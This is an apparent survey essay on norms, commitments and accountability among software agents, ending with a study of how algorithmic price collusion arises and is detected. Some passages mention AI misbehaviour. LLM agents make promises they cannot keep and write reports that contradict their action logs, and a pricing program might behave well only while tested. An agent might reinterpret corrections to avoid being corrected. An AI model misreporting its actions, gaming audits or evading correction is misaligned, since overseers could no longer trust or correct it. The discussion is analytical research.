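The buyer's claim to this seal comes from one offer, but sellers also have general duties, such as replacing faulty parts. Singh represents these duties with metacommitments, which are commitments about other commitments. An example is "Whenever a buyer reports a faulty part, I will commit to replacing it", whereas "The seal will arrive by Friday" is an ordinary commitment. Singh considers the norms of a society to be its metacommitments.

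Not every general policy is a norm. An agent might agree to every request out of personal kindness, without owing this to anyone. If the agent takes on a role that requires such helpfulness, it owes that helpfulness to the group, and the policy becomes a norm.

Singh calls a group, together with its roles and their commitments, a "sphere of commitment". The group itself counts as an agent, so it and its members can have commitments to each other. An agent that registers as a seller takes on the seller's commitments, and may have to give up the role to escape them. Roles can also conflict. In Singh's example, a manager may be unable to do his job properly because his son is on the staff.

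From these parts, Singh builds definitions of several more familiar notions:

- A *pledge* is a commitment that at least one of the agents explicitly represents, such as the order for the door seal.
- An *ought* is a commitment that a member owes to the group and cannot cancel, although the group can release the member. In symbols, it is C(x, G, G, p), where member x owes result p to group G, and G is also the group that settles disputes.
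- A *taboo* is a commitment by every member to the group not to do something. Members never discuss it, nobody can cancel it or release anyone from it, and the group may expel a member who breaks it.
- A *convention* is an unspoken metacommitment by every member to the group, which members cannot cancel either. It produces further commitments, as when everyone is expected to reply to whoever writes to them.

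Singh does not define "obligation" separately, because people use the word sometimes for a pledge and sometimes for an ought. Conventions in Singh's sense are more demanding than Lewis's, which people can keep up without owing each other anything. Singh also discusses collective commitments, which members may give up only if they all believe the goal is impossible and all know that they believe it. These consist of individual commitments to the group, whereas Gilbert's joint commitment belongs to the members together.

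The same act can have different sources in this scheme. If Andy damages a car in a car park, he might repair it because he had borrowed it and pledged to make good any damage. He might instead be following a convention of his society, or acting on personal principle in a society that doesn't expect him to repair it.

The 1999 paper set out how these notions relate but left out time, and it left their formal semantics (the exact account of when each statement is true) to later work. Researchers have since made parts of the scheme executable. Singh's later essay describes how to turn a set of commitments into a finite state machine (a list of states and the steps allowed between them), which an agent can run even if it cannot reason.

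### Kibble's scoreboards

Most of the commitments discussed so far are promises to do something, but agents also make claims, such as "this is an original part". In many older designs, an agent makes a claim to change what the hearer believes. Rodger Kibble, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, objected that if agents fully control their own beliefs, nothing another agent says need affect them. In *Beyond BDI?* (2005; BDI stands for "belief, desire, intention"), he proposed using Brandom's scorekeeping instead, so that an agent that makes a claim commits itself to defending it if challenged.

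In Kibble's proposal, each agent keeps four lists about every other agent:

1. commitments that the other agent acknowledges;
2. commitments that the scorekeeper attributes to it;
3. entitlements that the other agent claims;
4. entitlements that the scorekeeper attributes to it.

Suppose the seller's agent tells the buyer's agent that the seal is an original part. The buyer's agent adds this to the first two lists. If dealers treat every original part as having the manufacturer's guarantee, the buyer's agent also adds "this seal has a guarantee" to the second list, though the seller's agent never mentioned one. The seller's agent has claimed to be entitled to what it said, which goes on the third list. The buyer's agent normally grants the entitlement and adds it to the fourth, because agents that questioned everything would get nothing done. It can then repeat the claim to the neighbour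 and, if the neighbour doubts it, answer that the seller said so.

A challenge puts the entitlement in doubt, and the agent that made the claim has to defend its entitlement. Kibble distinguishes three kinds of challenge. The buyer's agent could dispute the content by pointing out that the photograph shows another maker's logo. It could question the seller's reliability by citing parts the seller has mislabelled before. Or it could question the seller's status, if only the manufacturer can certify a part as original. The other agents must grant the entitlement if the defence succeeds, but they need not rely on the claim if it fails.

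Singh's model has a single public record of commitments. In Kibble's, each agent keeps its own scoreboard, so the buyer's agent may record that the seller is committed to a guarantee while the seller's agent has no such entry. Kibble also objects that Singh treats informing as a commitment "that" something is true, which doesn't specify what the speaker has to do. On Kibble's account, the speaker has to answer challenges to the claim.

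Kibble sketched rules for updating the scoreboards but described Brandom's kind of commitment as "not implemented" and only partially formalised, by Mark Lance and Philip Kremer. One unsolved problem was which claims an agent should give up when it withdraws a conclusion that follows from them. Suppose an agent has claimed that the seal is original and that all original seals fit this dishwasher. If it later withdraws the conclusion that the seal fits, it has to give up at least one of the two claims.

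Kibble (2007), in *Norms and accountability in multi-agent societies*, added some data structures in Z, a notation for specifying software. An agent's norms are a subset of the inferences it can make. A norm about killing, for instance, is a set of inferences that lead to "do not kill" in most circumstances and to "you may kill" in a few, such as self-defence. This allows for exceptions, but the specification covers only one agent at a time. Kibble left for later the question of how a society of agents comes to share norms, which is central on the practice view.

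### Peer pressure among programs

A marketplace operator can enforce norms by suspending sellers, but on the open web there may be no authority that all agents recognise. Agents that care about norms also deal there with agents that follow only their own interests. Kibble argues that the agents then have to enforce norms themselves, by being disposed both to avoid violations and to punish them.

Kibble suggests two penalties. With ostracism, an agent refuses an offender's messages for a set time, or until the offender justifies what it did. With blacklisting, the agent reports the offence to agents it trusts, which can decide whether to act. Punishment often works on people through shame, which software presumably doesn't feel, but an agent excluded from a market loses business, and its owner may notice and repair or replace it. Kibble also wants the accused to have a chance to explain first,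 because it may have misunderstood the norm or be following a different group's norms.

Peer pressure enforces whatever the peers happen to want. A cartel could use the same two penalties on a dealer who cuts prices.

### What fulfils a commitment?

On the practice view, people's norms are visible in how they hold one another to account. Commitments fit this view better than impersonal obligations because they specify who can complain and to whom. They can also be revised without repealing a rule, for example when the neighbour releases the dealer from a commitment.

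But a ledger of commitments works only if the parties agree on what fulfils each one. Suppose the seal arrives on Friday and fits, but is another maker's copy. The dealer considers the commitment fulfilled, but the neighbour considers it violated. Singh requires an objective test, and distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor. This is a good reason to word commitments carefully, but by Wittgenstein's argument someone still has to apply the words.

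Singh recognises that the parties need a shared understanding of their terms. A stockbroker who quotes a price is reporting the last trade, whereas a shop that quotes one is usually offering to sell. Singh would record these conventions as further commitments. The parties would then have to agree on what fulfils those commitments, so the regress starts again. In practice the group ends it by settling disputes, but the formula contains only the group's name, not how its members decide.

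Kibble's scoreboards can at least represent the dispute, because the dealer's agent and the neighbour's agent can record different verdicts. But the 2005 paper concentrates on which commitments are in force and leaves aside what counts as fulfilling them, which would be the hardest part for a commitment not to collude.

Writing a practice down can also change it. In *Discourse as practice*, Kibble discusses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who did fieldwork among the Kabyle of northern Algeria. Bourdieu found that people's different ways of observing the farming calendar caused no trouble in daily life, but could contradict one another once someone collected them on paper. People may also revise a practice after seeing it written down. If the marketplace recorded every dealer's customs about returns in one ledger, the dealers might start having disputes they had never had before. In *Communication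 Breakdown?*, Kibble later described social norms of appropriateness as "resistant to formalisation".

### Can software owe anyone anything?

Both models treat software agents as parties to commitments. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because nobody can really hold a program to account.

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A captioning program that outputs "there is a tiger" for pictures of tigers conforms to a norm. If a person says this and a friend replies that the animal is a leopard, the two can argue about stripes and spots, or even about whose standard to accept. The person also has to live with the mistake, whereas the program cannot "suffer the consequences".

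*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues in Brandom's terms that language models undertake no commitments. People decide whether a model's output is correct and answer for acting on it. On this view, more capable models still wouldn't undertake commitments, because doing so depends on a speaker's position among others. Others must be able to challenge and sanction the speaker, and the speaker must bear the consequences.

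Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, are more favourable to the models. Developers commonly train a model by asking people to compare its answers, then adjusting it towards the answers those people prefer. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback in this training as a sanction of the kind Brandom describes. They admit it remains unclear whether such a model counts as a rational agent in Brandom's sense.

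I don't think training answers the objection. Training can explain why a model's behaviour agrees with a norm, but that is only what Schlangen calls conformance. Brandom's scorekeepers assess one another, but the model cannot tell the raters during training that they have misjudged an answer.

A simpler reply is to make the seller the debtor, just as Noriega and colleagues hold people responsible for the rules their agents break. Schlangen himself takes this view of the "commitments" that an organisation's systems make. Singh's notation needs no change to express this, since the agent's message creates a commitment that the seller owes. If the seal never arrives, the buyer gets a refund from the seller without having to settle whether the program promised anything.

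This works only if the seller can keep the promises that the agent makes. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies Singh's ideas to LLM agents that promise things they can't do in their deployment. For example, an agent might promise to email the buyer when the seal ships, even though it has no access to an email account. The buyer would then have a fair complaint against the seller, even if the seller didn't know about the promise.

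### Agents that answer for what they do

A seller can pay for an agent's mistake without being able to explain the mistake. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want agents to give explanations and to demand them from others. They think norms and commitments are necessary for this but not enough. They adopt a three-stage process from research on human institutions. One party reports what it did, the two parties discuss the report, and then the other party judges it and chooses a remedy, such as compensation or a change in procedure.

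Cranefield and Oren imagine a robot delivering supplies after an earthquake. It hits an obstacle that was not on its map and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its norms allow this only if its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour. A ledger would have recorded only the late delivery, whereas the discussion showed the operator that the robot had followed its norm and that the norm needed to change.

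People are accountable in this story too. The operator also tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance, and a few days later several stop working. A supervisor investigates and finds that the operator should have consulted a technician.

Nobody has yet built agents that can do all of this. Matteo Baldoni and colleagues have implemented the reporting stage, but for agents that share a common view of the task. Agents on an open marketplace have different designers and may disagree about what the task was. Cranefield and Oren list many open problems, including what records an agent should keep and when an explanation is worth asking for. For example, if a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and the trip takes 31, most passengers would not ask why, but one who missed an expensive flight might.

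Records would be especially important for LLM agents, which can produce a plausible excuse whether or not it is true. *Empty Commitments* cites research in which agents wrote reports that differed from the logs of their actions. A buyer who asks why the seal is late should therefore want to see the log as well as the agent's explanation.

An agent that explained itself honestly would meet part of Fenoglio's standard, because others could challenge it. It is less clear that the agent would bear any consequences, since if the marketplace suspends it, the seller loses sales and can start again with a fresh copy. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give software the necessary standing. Such institutions would at least have to carry an agent's record over from one copy to the next.

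## Simulations in which agents learn norms from one another

A newcomer to the dealers' forum can learn what its members won't tolerate by watching what they do and whom they criticise. Several research groups have built simulated agents that learn norms in a similar way, so designers don't have to write the norms in advance.

### A shared classification of acts

Much of this work draws on a framework by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) examines how a group can keep order when no government punishes wrongdoers and people have no built-in taste for obeying rules. The members then have to punish offenders themselves, for example by refusing to deal with them. To do this, they need a shared scheme that classifies acts as punishable or not, and each member needs a reason to take part.

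The model has one seller and two buyers who don't care about each other. Suppose a dealer supplies door seals to two repair shops and sends one of them a cheap copy. The dealer can do without one customer for a while, but not both. The second shop would rather keep buying than join a boycott. But if it keeps buying, the first shop will conclude that boycotts no longer work, and won't join one when the second shop is the victim. So the second shop joins, provided it expects to need the same protection later. The boycott also depends on both shops counting a copy as an offence. If the second shop thinks copies are good enough, it won't know that a boycott is due.

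Hadfield and Weingast focus mainly on law, where an institution such as a court or the elders of a village supplies the classification. Without such an institution, the agents have to work out the classification from one another's behaviour.

### Inferring norms from conduct

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, start from a Markov game, a standard model of several agents acting over time. It has four main parts:

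- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and what everyone does;
- a reward function for each agent.

For the two sellers, a state could be their stocks and listed prices, an action could be a new price, and the reward would be profit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

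A norm-augmented Markov game adds a set of possible norms to a Markov game. Each norm is a function ν that takes an agent's history (the states it has been in and what it did there) and returns 1 for a violation or 0 for compliance. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two kinds, prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition specifies an action and a forbidden result. In their simulated world, where agents gather apples beside a river that slowly fills with dirt, one prohibition is "don't step onto a square that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory". An obligation specifies a trigger, a goal and a deadline, as in "if you are a cleaner and more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, clean it within 20 steps".

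Each agent assigns a probability P(ν) to each norm and suffers a cost C(ν) if it breaks one that holds. If R is its ordinary reward and h its history, it tries to maximise

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h)

where the sum runs over all the possible norms. An agent that is 60 per cent sure of a norm, and would suffer a cost of 1 for breaking it, therefore counts a breach as a loss of 0.6. In practice, the agents simplify. Some comply only with norms whose probability has reached a threshold, and others regularly draw a random set of norms to follow, in which the more probable norms appear more often. An agent collects apples within the limits of the prohibitions until something triggers an obligation, and then it works on the obligation.

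Agents revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a norm is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely the observed action would be if the norm held. To calculate that likelihood, an agent assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain and that the same norms apply to all. This is often false, since the others may be learning too, but it spares the agent from working out what each of them believes about the norms.

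### One update, step by step

Suppose a new seller's agent can see how established dealers answer proposals to fix prices. It gives the rule "don't accept such a proposal" a probability of 0.05, the starting value in the simulations. Accepting would earn a dealer 1 unit and refusing would earn nothing. Breaking the norm, if there is one, would lose the dealer 1 unit. The agent also assumes, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents do, that dealers choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value.

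1. If there is no norm, accepting is worth 1 and refusing 0. A dealer refuses with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27.
2. If there is a norm, accepting is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as refusing. A dealer refuses with probability 0.5.
3. A dealer refuses. The norm scores 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the absence of a norm scores 0.95 × 0.27 ≈ 0.256.
4. The new probability of the norm is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.256) ≈ 0.09.

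After nine refusals the probability is 0.93. A tenth raises it to 0.96, above the simulations' threshold of 0.95, and the agent starts to refuse proposals itself. If it then sees one dealer accept, the probability falls to just under 0.95 and the agent stops complying until it sees another refusal.

A refusal is good evidence here because it seems to go against the dealer's interests. If accepting would have lost the dealer 3 units, a refusal would raise the probability only from 0.050 to 0.051.

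This way of learning could go badly wrong in a cartel. A member that could win customers by undercutting the others, but doesn't, also seems to be acting against its interests, so the newcomer would learn a norm against price cuts. It might draw the same conclusion from watching two pricing algorithms that had simply learned to keep prices high. The newcomer would be less easily misled if it could foresee that undercutting might start a price war, because it would then see that holding back was profitable.

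### What the agents learned

Once enough agents believe in a norm, they comply with it, and their compliance gives other agents, including newcomers, evidence for it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call the result a normative equilibrium if the agents have come to hold the same beliefs, mostly comply with the norms they believe in, and have no incentive to do otherwise. They tested several parts of this account, with 13 runs for each condition.

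In the first experiment, a learner with 68 candidate rules watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. After 300 steps, it had learned 83 per cent of the five norms on average, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the rules it had accepted were norms that the others held. For example, it sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. It also updated each rule independently, so several overlapping rules could gain support from the same observation.

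The learner made the opposite mistake with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no such duty, though a person might have noticed that the farmer was trying.

The five norms clearly benefited the group. Agents that followed them earned more in total, and far fewer of their orchards dried up.

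Norms did not always survive when the population changed. In a group of six, where a novice replaced each agent that died, a prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations often died out even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a novice might have only one agent to learn it from. The agents also redrew their set of norms every ten steps and could drop an obligation halfway through carrying it out.

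In the last experiment, three novices started with no established norms but still converged on shared ones, although many of these were pointless, such as "don't move when you are facing east". The novices resemble Dietrich and Spiekermann's dreamers, who wake up expecting a certain behaviour of one another for no good reason. Each novice wrongly assumes that the others know the norms, but they all act on their guesses in front of one another, which makes the guesses increasingly accurate.

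The agents in these simulations don't criticise or punish one another. They comply because their designers gave them an aversion to breaking any norm they believe in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan wanted to study how agents learn the content of norms separately from what motivates agents to follow them, and they suggest adding sanctions later. On the practice view, the simulations lack an important part of a norm, which is that people object when others break it. If dealers avoided price-fixing but never objected when someone else did it, Brandom and Rouse would doubt that the dealers had a norm against it.

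### Silly rules

Agents that enforce a norm have to learn how to punish, which takes practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, using groups of eight agents that move around a grid eating berries. The agents learn from scratch, by trial and error, which actions bring rewards (reinforcement learning). A berry is worth four points, but one colour is poisonous. An agent that eats a poisonous berry gets only one point for each berry it eats, starting 100 steps later. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one did the harm.

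An agent can also fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In some runs, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others to change colour, and whoever shot it gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Other runs added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. The researchers call this a "silly rule", like the customs about headwear in many societies.

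Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one they did, and the group ended up better off even counting the reward lost to punishments. Groups that also had the silly rule learned to avoid the poison faster, and for a period in the middle of training they collected more total reward than groups with only the useful taboo. Köster and colleagues explain that the silly rule produces more offenders early on, so the agents get more practice at catching them. An agent catches offenders in the same way whichever taboo they broke, but it has to learn separately to avoid each berry. When the researchers put single agents in an otherwise empty room with an offender, those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish.

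A trivial rule, such as requiring a white background in every photograph, might help a marketplace in the same way if it got dealers used to reporting offences. It might also help a cartel, since practice at enforcement helps with any rule. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, an earlier version of the study, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that they did not show how norms emerge. They chose the taboos themselves and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. They also made offenders change colour, a visible sign that is missing when sellers fix prices.

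### Learning what to punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents also have to learn the classification. In one game, sixteen agents can replant berry bushes in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half prefer green. Each agent would also rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and can turn grey when they eat, which makes it easy to spot those who don't contribute.

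Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts from what the agent sees whether the group would punish the agent in front of it. The classifier learns from a public record of each time one agent could have shot another, and whether it did. An agent receives a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it doesn't. So agents have a motive to punish what the others punish, but they have to learn what that is from the record.

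Groups with the classifier and the bonus were more likely than groups without them to converge on a single colour, and they earned more. They didn't punish more often in this game, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they punished. A chance pattern in the early, mostly random shooting could grow into a norm as agents joined in. Some groups ended up planting blue, although every agent in them would have preferred red or green.

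When each agent could learn only from sanctions it had seen itself, groups did worse than with the public record, though still better than without a classifier. This suggests that a marketplace operator could help dealers share a norm by publishing complaints and their outcomes. The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning after a certain point, because otherwise the groups' earnings rose early and then collapsed. This may be because once agents stop doing something, the record contains no new examples of it and the classifier no longer labels it as wrong. A norm against collusion could have the same problem, since newcomers to a market where it works well would rarely see anyone punished for breaking it.

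The experiment shows that agents can come to share a norm that no designer chose if they see one another's sanctions and want to punish as the group does. It doesn't show that people or commercial pricing agents work this way, and tests of LLM agents are better evidence about pricing agents. The blue bushes also show that a group can firmly maintain a norm that is bad for all its members. A norm that was good for the members and bad for outsiders, such as buyers, should be at least as easy to maintain.

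### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

Joel Leibo, who worked on both berry studies, has since helped to develop a general theory in which sanctions define norms. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, build the definition in stages:

- A *sanction* is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval.
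- A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent.
- A convention has *generic scope* if it holds among all the members of a large group of strangers, and narrow scope if it holds only within, say, a family.
- A behaviour is *normative* if a conventional pattern of sanctioning, with generic scope, encourages it or discourages its opposite.

The convention here is in the sanctioning, so a norm can exist even if many people break it. A norm can also exist without anyone being able to state it. For example, people generally agree on when someone is standing too close, but they have no common formula for the right distance.

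By this definition, the dealers who silently disapprove of price-fixing have no norm against it, because unexpressed disapproval is not a sanction. The Athenian students who punished generous contributors out of revenge were not enforcing a norm either, unless they did it because it was the accepted thing to do. The sugar refiners are harder to classify. They sanctioned one another constantly and appealed to precedent, but fourteen firms whose representatives met every week were not a large group of strangers.

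The definition suits the operator of an open system, who can observe sanctions without looking inside the agents. The operator can less easily tell whether a sanction is based on precedent or mere anger. Brandom would also object that a pattern of sanctioning is still only a regularity, and that if it determines what is normative, a group can't be mistaken in what it punishes. Leibo and colleagues would probably accept this, since they hold that people construct what is appropriate and that what they construct sometimes stabilises bad behaviour.

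### Learning without a perfect teacher

The simulated agents all take some source of evidence at face value. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues treat the record of sanctions as correct, and those of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assume that everyone else knows the norms. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Learning Normativity* (2020) that no source deserves this much trust. One of Demski's examples is language learning. People make mistakes in their own language, so copying them means copying their mistakes too, and people who correct others can also be wrong.

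Written sources have similar faults. Some researchers train agents on children's stories to teach them social norms, but *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that even stories only ten years old may contain parenting norms that people have since given up.

Demski therefore wants a system that can learn even though any piece of feedback might be wrong, and that can reinterpret old feedback in light of new feedback. Suppose a dealer accuses a rival of collusion, and later evidence shows that the manufacturer had raised its prices. A classifier like Vinitsky's would already have counted the accusation as an example of what the group punishes. Demski's system could reclassify the accusation as a mistake and perhaps give that dealer's future feedback less weight. This is closer to Rouse's view that people can hold others to account badly.

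People would also need to give the system feedback on how to interpret their feedback, and feedback on that, and so on, in a regress much like Wittgenstein's. Demski's response is to have the system learn at all these levels together, so that what it learns at one level can inform the others, instead of having a designer fix the highest level by hand. But an agent free to reinterpret any correction could use that freedom to avoid being corrected. Demski was proposing a research agenda and did not claim to have solved this problem.

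Agents that learn norms also need a way to represent them. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that lists of preferences and free text are both inadequate. An instruction such as "be fair to buyers" doesn't distinguish a lasting value from a passing wish, and gives a system little to reason from in a new case. They propose "thick models of value", which give values and norms enough structure for a system to make such distinctions, consider the social setting of people's choices, and apply a value in a new area. A thick model of the norm against collusion might record that the norm exists to protect buyers, so that an agent could work out that warning a rival about a dangerous part is acceptable.

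Anyone can write a norm in free text, and it can mention anything. Structured norms are easier to check and combine, but someone has to decide in advance what they can express. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents learned norms without being told which ones held, but they could learn only from 68 candidates that the researchers had generated from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary included terms for apples, dirt, territory, roles, payments and the direction an agent faces. A designer would have to add terms for stating a norm against collusion before agents could learn one this way.

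## Why the absence of collusion is hard to specify

An operator can observe prices and quantities, which makes them the obvious terms to add, but a cartel and a pair of independent sellers can produce exactly the same ones.

### A market with two sellers

Suppose each of the two sellers decides every week how many boxes of door seals to put on sale. The price of a box, in pounds, is 120 minus the total number on sale, and the boxes cost the sellers nothing. Economists call a market like this, where sellers choose quantities and the total determines the price, a Cournot market.

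If a seller offers q boxes and the rival offers r, the seller earns q × (120 − q − r). Its earnings are highest when q = (120 − r)/2. When both sellers choose their best quantity, each offers 40 boxes, the price is £40 and each earns £1,600 a week. Neither can gain by changing its quantity alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Economists usually treat it as the competitive benchmark.

The sellers could earn more by offering only 30 boxes each. The price would rise to £60 and each would earn £1,800. But if one keeps to 30, the other earns the most by offering 45. The price then falls to £45, and the cheat earns £2,025 that week while the loyal seller earns £1,350.

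Cheating is less attractive if the rival responds. Suppose that after any cheating, both sellers go back to 40 boxes for good. Let d be a seller's discount factor, the value today of a pound that arrives next week. Colluding for ever is worth 1,800/(1 − d). Cheating brings 2,025 now and 1,600 in every later week, which is worth 2,025 + 1,600d/(1 − d). Multiplying both by (1 − d), a seller keeps colluding if

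1,800 ≥ 2,025(1 − d) + 1,600d

So d must be at least 225/425, or about 0.53. Almost any seller who expects to be in business next month is that patient.

The punishment can be temporary. One week of competition costs the cheat £200, less than the £225 it gained, but two weeks are enough to deter a patient seller. The collusion can also be partial. If each seller offers 35 boxes, the price is £50, each earns £1,750, and the threat of permanent competition deters cheating for any discount factor of at least 3/11.

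Now suppose two sellers have no contact and each pays £30 a box. The best quantity for each is (90 − r)/2, so each offers 30 boxes and the price is £60. An operator who sees only quantities and prices cannot distinguish them from the cartel. Their profits are different, but the operator can't work out profits without knowing costs.

| Conduct | Boxes offered | Price | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
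| Independent, no costs | 40 and 40 | £40 | £1,600 each |
| Colluding, no costs | 30 and 30 | £60 | £1,800 each |
| One seller cheats, no costs | 45 and 30 | £45 | £2,025 and £1,350 |
| Independent, cost of £30 a box | 30 and 30 | £60 | £900 each |

The benchmark also depends on how the market works. If the sellers posted prices instead of choosing quantities, and every buyer went to the cheaper seller, the sellers would undercut each other until the price reached their cost. If they had no costs, even a price of £40 would then look suspicious.

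### High prices

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) says that definitions of collusion vary from paper to paper, but many include sustained high prices. A regulator could define collusion as any price above the competitive level. If it doesn't know the sellers' costs, though, it will wrongly treat the pair who pay £30 a box as colluding.

Knowing the costs would not prevent every mistake. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the economist Joseph Harrington (2019) points out that firms could lobby the government for a minimum price. Prices would then be high without any collusive arrangement.

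Prices can also be high by accident. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study programs that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales and ignore what rivals charge. In simulations with a standard amount of experimentation, the same pair of programs ended near the competitive price in one run, near the collusive price in another, and between the two in a third. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) concludes that unusually high profits don't establish tacit collusion, and that no single criterion can identify it.

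A regulator who watches for price rises would also miss collusion that stops a price from falling. Suppose the independent sellers' cost drops from £30 a box to nothing. Competition would bring the price down from £60 to £40, but if the sellers agree to leave it at £60, the regulator sees no rise.

### Agreements

Whether sellers have colluded illegally depends mostly on how they arrived at their prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have interpreted this as a ban on agreements among competitors to limit competition. Judges have described an agreement as "a meeting of minds" or "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". According to Harrington, judges almost always want evidence that the firms communicated. If a seller raises its price hoping a competitor will follow, and the competitor does,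 neither has broken this law.

Judge Stephen Breyer (later a Supreme Court justice) explained in 1988 why courts tolerate such pricing. He wrote that it was not desirable, but that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. A court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors will react.

European Union law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by associations of firms, and "concerted practices". The Court of Justice uses "concerted practices" for coordination short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. Firms are still allowed to adapt intelligently to what they expect their rivals to do. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines the gap this leaves when self-learning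 programs coordinate prices without human input or explicit agreement.

A definition based on agreement wrongly counts sellers as colluding when they agree on £40, the price they would have charged anyway. US courts treat price-fixing as illegal *per se*, without investigating its effects in each case, so these sellers break the law even though buyers lose nothing. There are good reasons to punish them, since sellers who agree on £40 this week may agree on £60 next week. But the law then punishes a risk of collusion, rather than collusion in the sense of keeping prices above the competitive level.

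The same definition misses two programs that learn, without exchanging a message, to offer 30 boxes each and punish any departure. Harrington thinks US courts would probably not find an agreement here, because an agreement requires mutual understanding and it is doubtful that programs understand anything. He cites John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and passes for a speaker without understanding a word. The case would be different if the programs coordinated through messages unrelated to competition. Existing law is therefore easier to apply to an LLM agent that writes "let's both stay at £60" than to one that simply keeps its price at £60.

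### Rewards and punishments

Under Harrington's own definition, firms collude when they "use strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme". Rivals reward a firm that charges a high price today by charging high prices tomorrow, and they retaliate if it charges a low price. The threat to return to 40 boxes is a scheme of this kind. The definition correctly excludes both the independent sellers with high costs and the firms that obtained a minimum price from the government.

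Courts have avoided this approach because they cannot observe a manager's thinking. Harrington argues that a pricing program's strategy can, in principle, be inspected. He proposes banning certain pricing algorithms outright. To find out whether a firm uses one, officials would read its pricing program's code, or feed the program market data and see what prices it sets.

It is difficult to decide which algorithms belong on the list. Harrington suggests comparing two probabilities:

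probability that the ban covers an algorithm, if it is collusive ÷ probability that the ban covers it, if it is competitive

If a ban covered 80 per cent of collusive algorithms and 10 per cent of competitive ones, the ratio of the two percentages would be 8. A higher ratio is generally better, though the ban with the highest ratio might miss too many collusive algorithms. Harrington is fairly optimistic that a good list exists. Automated pricing helps firms estimate demand, react quickly to changes and tailor prices to customers, and none of this requires them to influence their rivals' future prices.

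A crude version of such a ban would catch some ordinary competition, such as the door-seal agent's policy of always undercutting its cheapest rival. When the rival cuts or raises its price, the agent does the same. In a test based only on whether low prices follow low prices, this would look like punishment.

Banning all use of rivals' past prices would be even worse, and Harrington warns against such a ban outside the simplest markets. Wu and Zeevi prove that in their model, sellers who take rivals' prices into account learn the true demand, and the market converges to the competitive price. These sellers also earn more than those who ignore their rivals. The ban would therefore forbid the learning that makes this market competitive.

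Checking a program for collusion is also difficult in practice. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) argues that officials can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a program might receive. A program could also behave well only while being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Reading the code reveals little if the program is a neural network.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) looks for signs of collusion in the structure of the strategies, without knowing demand or a benchmark price. In a market with two sellers and three possible prices, which has 101 Nash equilibria, five features of the strategy graphs correlated strongly with how collusive an equilibrium was. An LLM agent that can post thousands of prices and read the dealers' forum would be far harder to represent this way.

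Harrington's definition doesn't cover high prices that arise without punishment. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes studies of programs that keep no record of the previous round, so they can't retaliate. Some still reach high prices because they make the statistical mistake of treating the average profit from each price as roughly constant, when it depends on a rival that is learning at the same time. Buyers still pay too much, but economists who share Harrington's view would call this a failure to maximise profit rather than collusion.

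### Auditing for regret

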